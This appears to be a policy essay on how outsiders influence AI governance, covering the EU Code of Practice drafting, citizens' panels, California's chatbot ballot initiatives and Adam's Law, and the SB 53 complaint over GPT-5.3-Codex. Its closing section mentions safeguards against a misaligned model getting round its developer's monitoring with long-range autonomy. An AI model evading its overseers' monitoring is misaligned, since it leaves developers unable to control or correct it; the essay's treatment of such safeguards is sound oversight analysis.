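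The Commission also hired outside consultancies to help run the process. According to insiders, their work included reviewing or summarising the written comments for the people drafting the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about their hiring, because the firms had ties to AI developers. Microsoft, for example, gave the lead consultancy, Wavestone, a partner award in late 2024. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

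### What changed between the drafts

The clearest documented change to the safety part of the Code concerned discrimination. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which developers had to look for and reduce, and additional ones for them to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for it to become optional, and the experts moved it to the optional list in the third draft. Under that draft, developers would have to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to their model's most advanced capabilities.

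CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the experts' explanation that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as data protection law, were better suited to dealing with the optional risks. CDT replied that those laws do not protect people from the risks that general-purpose models pose to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also expressed "grave concern" about the drafts in a letter covered in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

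The text changed in the direction the companies wanted, and the people who changed it gave a legal argument for the change. Lobbying may have caused this, or the experts may have reached the same view independently. The minutes of the developers' workshops would help distinguish these explanations, because they could show what the companies asked for and how the chairs replied.

Most participants got a much more general answer. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that they had had little time since receiving comments on the first draft and had mainly clarified the text and added detail. In the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes". Participants can't learn from these statements what happened to their own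 comments.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, but developers did not get everything they wanted. The third draft still asked companies with the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators and set up channels for whistleblowers, according to the trade association techUK (2025). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was on the list for the developers' workshops, objected in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft kept two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk.

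The companies' strongest leverage was that the Commission wanted them to sign the Code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if they didn't. Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission underestimated its bargaining power, since it could give the Code official force without the companies' agreement. They also point out that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Softening the text was therefore a poor way to get Meta to sign.

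When the Code was finished, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen invited developers to sign it, saying it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and matched their needs, IAPP reported. Civil society groups had also worked on it for months, but some had already walked out. Others stayed because they feared the rules would be weaker without them, even though their presence made the process look more legitimate.

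### Mass comments and AI-written comments

A government that gets more comments doesn't necessarily learn more. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how US officials took three years to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles. They processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

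Language models let one person produce thousands of comments, each worded differently, so officials can no longer rely on repeated text to spot a campaign. This does the most harm when officials count how often a theme comes up, because anyone who sends in enough text can change the result. It does less harm when they look for arguments and answer each one once, since reworded copies mostly just add to the reading. This complicates the demand for counts in Canada. Counts would show whether ISED had summarised its submissions fairly, but a survey of a representative sample is a much better way to find out what Canadians think.

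Anonymous comments are a particular problem. About a third of the individuals who commented in the US consultation did not give their names, and many of these anonymous commenters strongly supported open models. Aaronson does not suggest that they were fake, and people can have good reasons to protect their privacy. But an agency that ran the consultation again in 2026 would have less reason to assume that each comment came from a different person. It could ask commenters to confirm their identity privately and still publish their comments without names.

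AI could also help people who now struggle to take part in consultations. A language model can explain NTIA's 52 questions in plain language and pick out the few that matter to a hospital. It can also compare two drafts of a code overnight, which would have helped a civil society group with one person on the job. Caputo argues that such tools could make it much easier for the public to question large official records. But the model might supply opinions as well as correct the grammar. Officials would then receive a polished comment that leaves out what they needed from the hospital's security chief, such as how many days her staff take to prepare for a new kind of attack.

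Caputo proposes that governments keep a dossier on each AI system that plays a part in an official decision. It would record what the system was for, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version it used. ISED named its four models and gave a success rate, but outsiders need to know how the ministry calculated that rate to judge whether it is meaningful. With the test results, the prompts and the published answers, a commenter could rerun the sorting and check whether her own comment had ended up under the right heading.

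## What do panels of randomly chosen citizens add?

Open consultations mostly attract people who already care about the subject. To reach everyone else, the organisers of a citizens' panel choose a group by lot to mirror the population, give its members evidence and time to discuss it, and ask what they recommend. Larger or longer versions are often called citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, counts more than 1,000 such exercises worldwide.

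### How a panel works

Organisers start by inviting people at random. Most people ignore the invitation, and those who accept differ from those who don't, so organisers set quotas and hold a second lottery among the volunteers. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland for which the national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The assembly had 40 members and made 20 proposals.

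Suppose 40% of a country's adults have a degree, and the organisers invite 10,000 people, 4,000 of them graduates. If 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others accept, 240 graduates and 120 others will volunteer. Drawing 100 of these volunteers at random would select about 67 graduates. With quotas, the organisers draw 40 graduates and 60 others, which matches the share of graduates in the population.

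Quotas only correct for traits the organisers measure. If a quarter of all non-graduates are enthusiastic about AI but half of the non-graduate volunteers are, the panel will have about 30 enthusiasts among its 60 non-graduates instead of 15. The organisers won't notice unless they ask volunteers about their attitudes to AI.

The members then read a briefing, question experts and talk in small groups, while facilitators try to stop a few people from dominating. They draft recommendations, vote on them and hand them to whoever commissioned the panel, who might not reply.

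A deliberative poll is a quicker alternative, and several exercises on AI have used one. The organisers write the proposals, and participants rate them before and after the discussion. This measures how people's opinions change when they learn more, but participants can't write their own proposals.

### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

Taiwan held a deliberative poll on 23 March 2024 about how large online platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official record, says that the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies. On the afternoon of the poll, 447 people met online in 44 groups. Twelve were for people who work in digital industries, some of whom the organisers had recruited directly.

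The organisers set quotas for sex, age and region but not for education, and about 88% of participants had been to college or graduate school. They wanted about half of the participants to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, but 93% were.

Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83% before the discussion to 56% after it. Most other proposals lost only a few points. Heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, for example, still had 86% support. Ministers relying on an ordinary survey would have seen overwhelming support for disclosure, without learning that much of it could disappear in an afternoon of discussion. The record doesn't show which arguments changed people's minds, so it is hard to tell whether participants had spotted a real problem or heard a one-sided case.

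In April, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asked them to label AI-generated content, cite sources and suspend accounts that kept posting deceptive material. Meta's representative agreed that labels were important but pointed out that AI-generated content isn't necessarily harmful. Google's representative described labels that YouTube had begun to introduce in March.

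In July 2024, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that covers advertising on large platforms. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains that platforms must verify who is paying for an advert, label deepfakes of people and remove suspected scams within 24 hours of being notified. A platform that fails to do so may have to join the advertiser in compensating victims. In May 2025, the government fined Meta about US$34,000 over two adverts that did not disclose who was behind them.

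Tang has described this as a direct result of the assembly. By Tang's account, more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of three policies, "so, it became law", and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%. If the assembly did lead to the law, it would be the clearest case of a citizens' panel changing the law on AI.

The ministry's own record supports a weaker claim. The ministry reports that the results align with the draft law, and its published survey results include no vote on such a bundle. None of the listed questions covers whether platforms should verify advertisers or compensate scam victims. Tang did tell the companies that participants wanted reliable verification, for example through digital signatures. But four days after the assembly, in a conversation published by SayIt (2024), Tang was already describing mandatory digital signatures for advertisers as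 a rule that would come "soon".

Taiwan's government had also been working on fraud before the assembly. The Ministry of Justice dates its anti-fraud strategy to July 2022, and by October 2023 platforms had to remove fraudulent investment adverts within 24 hours of a police notice (Taipei Times, 2023). The assembly may have strengthened the case for labelling deepfakes, and it let the minister tell Meta that the public supported the government. But Taiwan would probably have passed an anti-fraud law without it. The fall in scams is evidence that the law worked, but it doesn't show that the assembly led to the law.

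### Forums for AI companies

Meta has used deliberative polls since 2022, when it held one on the metaverse with Stanford University. It then held a forum on generative AI in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Before they came out, Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to bring this kind of input into its system.

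In November 2025, Stanford extended the idea to six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk jobs but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising anything. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

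A product team could use these answers, since "ask before you pay" is a specific design choice. But the companies' replies were vague. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of what the company already focused on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings and calls public consultation an important step, but does not name a product that Meta changed or a finding it rejected. OpenAI gave a much fuller account of what it did with its 2025 survey, although the people surveyed had no chance to discuss anything.

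The forum also did not cover the decisions with the highest stakes. Participants discussed how agents should behave, but nobody asked them which tests an agent should pass before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most capable public models, were not among the six companies. Stanford says more companies are joining the 2026 forum.

### Who frames the question?

The European Commission has held nine citizens' panels, with about 1,300 participants in total, according to the Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies*. The panels' members come from all 27 EU countries, and the quotas include education and social background, which Taiwan's quotas left out. For the 2026 panel, recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places.

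For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) sat in on every session of two earlier panels on technology. In the first, in 2023, the Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question left no room for the answer that Europe shouldn't put money into virtual worlds. Most of the experts were Commission staff. Academics were the next largest group, followed by company representatives and consultants. At one session, the organisers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without presenting another view. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. In the strategy it published that July, the Commission cited the panel mostly where it supported the Commission's own arguments.

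The second panel, on AI, brought together 60 Belgians over three weekends in 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU. It produced nine broad messages, and an official promised to pass them on to politicians. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met. Petit and Oleart report that participants were very critical of AI in the early sessions, and that the organisers responded by changing the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

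Petit and Oleart call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the panels made policies that large technology companies had helped to shape appear to have public support. Their evidence about how the organisers behaved is strong, because they were present. It is harder to show that this behaviour determined the recommendations, since no similar group discussed the same question with different experts, and many people want jobs and investment without any prompting. The Belgian panel's own report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, has chapters on AI's environmental footprint and on deepfakes as a "serious risk for people and democracy", so the participants did not simply endorse the technology.

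Organisers can make a panel's framing fairer. In the Stanford forum, academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance, and in Taiwan each group chose questions for the experts. A panel on AI could go further by letting a critic of the industry pick half the witnesses and letting members reject the question they were given. An organiser who wants a particular answer is unlikely to agree to either, so someone else would have to set the rules.

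The most recent European panel, in 2026, discussed "democratic resilience". The Brussels Times reports that around 150 people made 23 recommendations after three sessions. AI was one of many topics, including political transparency, social media, education and inequality. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the contributions "thoughtful and valuable", and the Commission said they would inform its work.

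The body that convenes a panel may still give it a proper answer. After a 2025 panel on the EU budget, the Commission attached the recommendations to its legislative proposal and invited the members back in February 2026, according to *23 recommendations on the EU budget*. The members could at least ask officials in person what had happened to their ideas.

### No panel has decided on a release

No citizens' panel is known to have had power over a developer's safety framework or the release of a frontier model. The panels on AI have been advisory and have dealt with online content, AI agents, public policy or AI in general. Rose mentions two more US panels, in Snohomish County and Utah, as ways of bringing public input into policy.

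There are many proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a call for a permanent one in the UK. Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They argue that AI companies and governments would be better off slowing down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. Inspectors could check whether they are all keeping their promises, but a rival government has little reason to trust inspectors who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of both companies and governments could provide that trust. But it is a big assumption that the US and Chinese governments would trust randomly chosen people on something so important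 to them.

A panel would be badly suited to some safety decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* gives the example of a technical incident, where specialists have to work out quickly what went wrong, often from information they can't share widely. The same problems apply to judging whether a model's weapons tests were sound. Speed is a problem too, since the 2026 European panel took three months.

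Panels could do more on standing rules that involve a trade-off. The hospital security chief's early-warning rule, for example, would protect patients by delaying a release to give hospitals notice, but it would also hold back a tool that other people could use to fix their own security flaws. Experts can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority on how much of one to give up for the other. A panel could hear from her and the developer, and recommend how many days' notice hospitals should get. She would almost certainly have to take part as a witness, because her chance of being drawn by lot is tiny.

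Frazier proposes a council of 100 Americans that would choose constitutions for AI models. Members would receive three months of training and serve two-year terms to make up for their lack of expertise. But experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so the council could have the same framing problem as the Belgian panel.

### Do governments follow the recommendations?

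The best-known figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in its 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. The OECD had data on whether authorities carried out the recommendations of 55 panels on various subjects. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of these cases, and none in about one in ten.

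These figures probably overstate panels' influence. An authority that acted on a panel's recommendations has more reason to publish what it did than one that ignored them. Some of the recommendations may also have matched existing plans, as in Taiwan, and modest recommendations are easier to adopt.

Even the number of proposals a government has adopted can be disputed. In 2020, the 150 members of France's climate convention made 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron said he accepted all but three. In early 2021, the members met again and graded the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. One of their proposals was to end domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under four hours. The law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours, which exempted many more routes. The government could count that proposal as adopted even if members thought the change had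 defeated its purpose.

### Cost and mandate

DemocracyNext concedes that assemblies are slow, expensive to run and hard to scale up. The Commission's panels need travel, hotels and live interpretation for 150 people. Taiwan's online format avoids most of that, but participants had only one afternoon, and on average they got just half a question more right in the quiz afterwards. Three weekends of discussion is a modest commitment for a rule that will apply to every large developer for years, but it would be hard to justify for each new model.

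A deeper objection is that nobody elected the panel. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, argues that panels ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people picked at random: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Voters who disagree with a panel can't vote it out, and they never heard the evidence that persuaded its members.

This is a good reason not to let a panel overrule a parliament. It is less convincing when the alternative is a company's leaders, whom the public didn't elect either and who profit from the release. Ireland avoided the problem on marriage equality and abortion by having panels make recommendations and the whole electorate decide in referendums. The panels gave voters a worked-out proposal to debate, and voters approved both changes.

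## Can outsiders put forward a binding rule themselves?

In Ireland, politicians decided which of the panels' recommendations went to a referendum. In California, outsiders can skip that step with a ballot initiative, which becomes law without the consent of the legislature or the governor if most voters approve it. In late 2025, Californians filed five initiatives on AI. The most prominent never reached the voters, but much of its content ended up in a state law.

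### How a ballot initiative works

A proponent sends the text of the proposed law to the state's attorney general with a $2,000 fee. Thomas Hiltachk enclosed a cheque for that amount when he filed the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* as OpenAI's lawyer. The attorney general then writes an official title and summary, including an estimate of the law's cost to the state. The proponent can start collecting signatures only after that, and has 180 days to do so.

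The main chatbot measure needed 546,651 signatures, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. That is the threshold for an ordinary law, and the official title in the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) calls the measure an "initiative statute". News reports disagree about the number. MEXC gives roughly 875,000, which is about what a constitutional amendment needs (8%), and Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* describes the measure as an amendment.

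A campaign can also have less than the full 180 days to qualify for a particular ballot. Supporters of that measure could legally collect signatures from 10 February to 10 August 2026, but officials had to finish verifying them by 25 June for the measure to appear on the November ballot. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* gives 17 April as the recommended date for submitting signatures for a random-sample check. That left 66 days to collect them, so the campaign would have needed more than 8,000 valid signatures a day.

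Proponents can withdraw an initiative at any time before the state certifies it for the ballot, so they can use it to bargain, offering to drop it if legislators pass something similar.

### Two rival measures become one

The chatbot initiatives grew out of a failed bill. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored a bill on companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. It would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, for example. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. He signed a milder bill by Senator Steve Padilla that required companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind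 minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine.

Common Sense Media filed its initiative on 22 October. The initiative reused much of the vetoed bill's language and went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. On 5 December, OpenAI filed a rival initiative that mostly repeated what Padilla's law already required. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that each measure contained a clause that would cancel the other if both passed. If 58% of voters had approved Common Sense Media's strict measure and 60% OpenAI's mild one, only OpenAI's would have become law. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative for this reason.

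A month later, the two sides merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) called itself the author of the joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. But OpenAI's lawyer, Hiltachk, submitted it as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative and remained its official proponent, and so held the formal power to withdraw it.

The merged measure dropped the original's ban on smartphones in schools, its ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, and its new right for families to sue. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the measure's full text, gave the attorney general the exclusive power to enforce the new duties. Companies had to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm", which the text defined as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. If a chatbot left a child severely depressed but physically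 unhurt, that harm would not have met the definition, although separate clauses covered emotional manipulation.

Common Cause (2026) and other groups warned legislators in a letter that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. In March, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them.

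The critics also worried that the measure would be hard to change. Legislators could amend it only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. One critic told LAist that this would stop the state from responding to new dangers within a year or two. The two-thirds rule might have mattered less than he feared, since the Senate later passed an early version of a stricter chatbot bill by 39 votes to 0. But companies could have challenged even a unanimous amendment in court by arguing that it didn't further the measure's purposes.

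When OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced the merger, they said they might withdraw if legislators acted. They had halted the effort by 1 July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The committee mentions the criticism just before the halt but doesn't say whether the criticism or action by legislators was the decisive reason.

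### What survived into Adam's Law

Padilla's new bill, SB 1119, became Adam's Law when Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. His mother, Maria, spoke at the signing, and OpenAI publicly supported the bill that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

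The first column below is based on *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), the California Legislative Analyst's Office's official analysis of Common Sense Media's initiative. The last column is based on the text of the law and a summary in the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

| | First initiative (2025) | Merged measure (January 2026) | Adam's Law (September 2026) |
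|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbots | Banned for minors if capable of listed harmful behaviour | Companies take reasonable steps to prevent harmful content | Companies take reasonable measures to prevent 14 listed behaviours |
| Time limits | None listed | Parents can set them | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes this |
| Audits | By state-certified auditors, with summaries in a public database | Every year; full reports confidential, summaries public | First by 2029, then every two years; reports to the state confidential, summaries public |
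| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Lawsuits by families | $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or triple the actual damages if that is more | No new right to sue | Actual damages and legal fees, for breaches of certain duties |
| Children's data | No sale without consent | No sale without a parent's consent | No sale of data gathered through the chatbot |

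The most important difference is in the first row. Under the first initiative, a company would have broken the law by offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, however hard it had tried to prevent this. Under Adam's Law, the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Since nobody can guarantee what a language model will say, the stricter rule might have kept minors off most general-purpose chatbots. Some supporters would have welcomed that, but minors would also have lost a homework tool.

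Families also get less under Adam's Law than they would have under the first initiative. If a chatbot's failures caused a child $100,000 of provable harm, the first initiative would have allowed damages of up to $300,000, while Adam's Law allows $100,000 plus legal fees. If the harm is purely emotional, the family has to show that it was serious. Adam's Law still offers more than the merged measure did, and it covers severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and discrimination as well as physical injury.

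The bill became weaker in its last months. The June draft required annual audits and let families seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and are added to compensation for the harm it caused. The final law requires audits every two years, doesn't include punitive damages and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032.

These changes came while the companies were negotiating over the text. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI worked with the bill's authors and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. A source described intense moments but would not say which points were in dispute, so nobody outside the talks can tell who asked for which change. Trade associations had also complained publicly that the bill was too burdensome.

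Forlini does give one specific result, that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill on the grounds that the company doesn't allow users under 18. This slightly overstates the exemption. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), frees such companies from most of the duties, but they must still either check users' ages and publish how they do it or give every user the protections meant for children.

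### How much credit does the initiative deserve?

The committee wrote that SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative". The merged measure and Adam's Law both require risk assessments, a published child safety policy, a crisis protocol and a way for third parties to report incidents. Their clauses on warning children that the company may notify a parent are almost identical. This overlap is better evidence of influence than any government consultation on AI has produced, because a reader can trace specific sentences from an outsider's proposal into law.

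But California would probably have passed a chatbot law in 2026 anyway. Before Common Sense Media filed its initiative, Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill "next year". The Raines' lawsuit and a letter from 42 state attorneys general added pressure. The initiative mostly influenced the law's contents, and the sentences that survived come from the version that OpenAI had agreed to. The law leaves out the two strictest parts of the original, the ban and the triple damages.

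The original measure may also have led OpenAI to negotiate. OpenAI opposed the 2025 bill, but within three months of Common Sense Media's filing it had helped write a measure stricter than its own. Some advocates told LAist that the company wanted to avoid a ban. However, The Gentle Light, summarising a news report, says the two organisations had been talking for more than a year, so they might have reached a deal without the threat of a vote.

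Other parts of the first initiative have weaker links to later laws. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) describes a law that makes social media companies financially liable if they fail to protect children. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports fines of $1 million per child in the same package, which matches the initiative's cap on some damages but doesn't show where legislators got the idea. Schools began enforcing limits on smartphones in July 2026, but under a law that already existed when the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed the initiative.

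### A private citizen's AI watchdogs

On 1 December 2025, Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's small boat charter business, filed two initiatives to create state watchdogs for AI. Unlike the chatbot rules for children, his initiatives directly addressed whether a company may release a powerful new model.

The first initiative would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed experts. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), large developers would have had to give the commission a safety plan and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities. If the plan was inadequate, the commission could have limited the expansion. The second watchdog would have approved AI companies' plans for keeping their promises to benefit the public. Outsiders would not have had a vote on either body, but the commission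 would have taken over some of the most important safety decisions from developers.

Both measures were cleared for signatures on 4 February 2026, and Oldham soon withdrew them. He told Politico, according to SFist, that he withdrew them "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". He said he had written the proposals himself, using chatbots for help with legal points, and had only wanted to raise awareness.

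OpenAI suspected that Oldham was not acting alone. It had found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and that his mother was a friend of and former investor with Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. It asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces campaign finance rules, to investigate. It also questioned whether he had links to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the group behind an initiative that could have reversed OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

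Oldham replied that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, that he had met Ravine only a few times a decade earlier, and that he had never heard of the coalition. Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had no connection to them. It also objected to what looked like a personal attack on an employee.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who was behind the measures, since voters should know if a company is secretly backing a law against its competitor. But the family ties it found are not evidence that Anthropic paid for or wrote anything. SFist describes no threat beyond the complaint and the investigation into Oldham's connections, so his claim of intimidation is hard to judge. Either way, a complaint that is routine legal work for a large company may make a person with no lawyer give up.

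The withdrawal probably didn't change the law, because Oldham had no campaign to collect the signatures. His proposals would also have been more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the chatbot measures. In December 2025, President Trump ordered legal action against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, but the order suggested leaving child safety to the states (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

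### Finding a legislator instead

Outsiders can also write a bill and persuade a legislator to introduce it. In California, a group that does this is called the bill's sponsor. The state's labour federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 despite business opposition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. According to Mondaq, the bill proposed to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Companies can draft bills too, as Anthropic has done at the federal level.

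A bill's sponsor gives up control of its text. Common Sense Media's 2025 bill had lost several provisions before Newsom vetoed it. Adam's Law drew on the initiative but had no outside sponsor, and the committee lists it as the author's own bill.

In return, other people get a chance to improve the proposal. Padilla made this argument against the merged initiative, saying that legislative hearings would let the wider public comment. The committee's analysis of his bill names groups that wanted it strengthened and businesses that wanted it relaxed, and gives many of their reasons. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists four committee hearings between April and July, totaling 75 minutes. That is not much time for a law of this length, and the negotiations with developers took place elsewhere.

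### What it costs

Writing a proposal has become the easy part. Oldham did it with a chatbot, and better tools are on the way. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people find, question and redraft AI legislation. The 24 people who tried parts of it mostly wanted to know how a bill would work in practice, such as what it covered and who would enforce it.

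Collecting signatures costs much more. SFist puts the usual cost in the millions. At an assumed $10 each, 546,651 signatures would cost about $5.5 million, not counting advertising or extra signatures to replace invalid ones. OpenAI was going to put at least $10 million into the joint campaign, according to two unnamed people cited by The Gentle Light. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

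The initiative is therefore formally open to everyone, but it favours companies and well-funded campaign groups. Even a group that can afford to collect the signatures may face a rival measure from a company that can outspend it, and Common Sense Media compromised before voters had seen either proposal. The threat of a vote still gives such a group bargaining power, since legislators and companies may make concessions to avoid one. Oldham had none because nobody expected his measure to reach the ballot.

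The hospital security chief would do better to ask a hospital association to sponsor a bill containing her early-warning rule. The association could supply lawyers, evidence and contacts in the legislature for far less than a signature campaign would cost. She would still need a governor willing to sign the bill, and developers would probably use meetings she doesn't attend to ask for a shorter notice period.

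## How can an outsider challenge an AI release today?

A bill can take a year to become law, and the model that worries the hospital security chief may be released next month. No US law gives her a right to have an objection heard before then. She can accuse the developer of breaking a law or a promise, try to interest an official who can sue, or embarrass the company in public. US officials review some models before release, but she has no part in those reviews.

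| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Who decides | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can complain, but only the attorney general can sue | The developer broke its own safety framework or misled people about it | A court | The law provides for fines |
| Lawsuit by a state | Attorneys general | For example, deceptive business practices or a public nuisance | A court | Yes, if the court orders it |
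| Private lawsuit under California's unfair competition law | People and groups that lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, and their own loss | A court | Yes, if the court orders it |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the article | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk | National authorities or the European Commission | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
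| Public pressure | Anyone | Nothing | The developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| US pre-release review | Developers and the government | The criteria are secret | The US government | Officially no, but the government has held models back |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bans them from misleading people about whether they do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the frameworks must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The state attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anyone can send the attorney general evidence of a violation, but outsiders can't bring the case themselves,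 demand documents or appeal if the attorney general doesn't act.

The first prominent test came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A High model removes bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, for example by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI therefore couldn't rule it out and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

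The dispute was over which safeguards those were. The framework has a table that describes each risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", or heavy use inside the company, and the safeguards column sets no other condition. But the risk column describes a model that could get round OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

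OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that combined High hacking skills with long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group supported its view of the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

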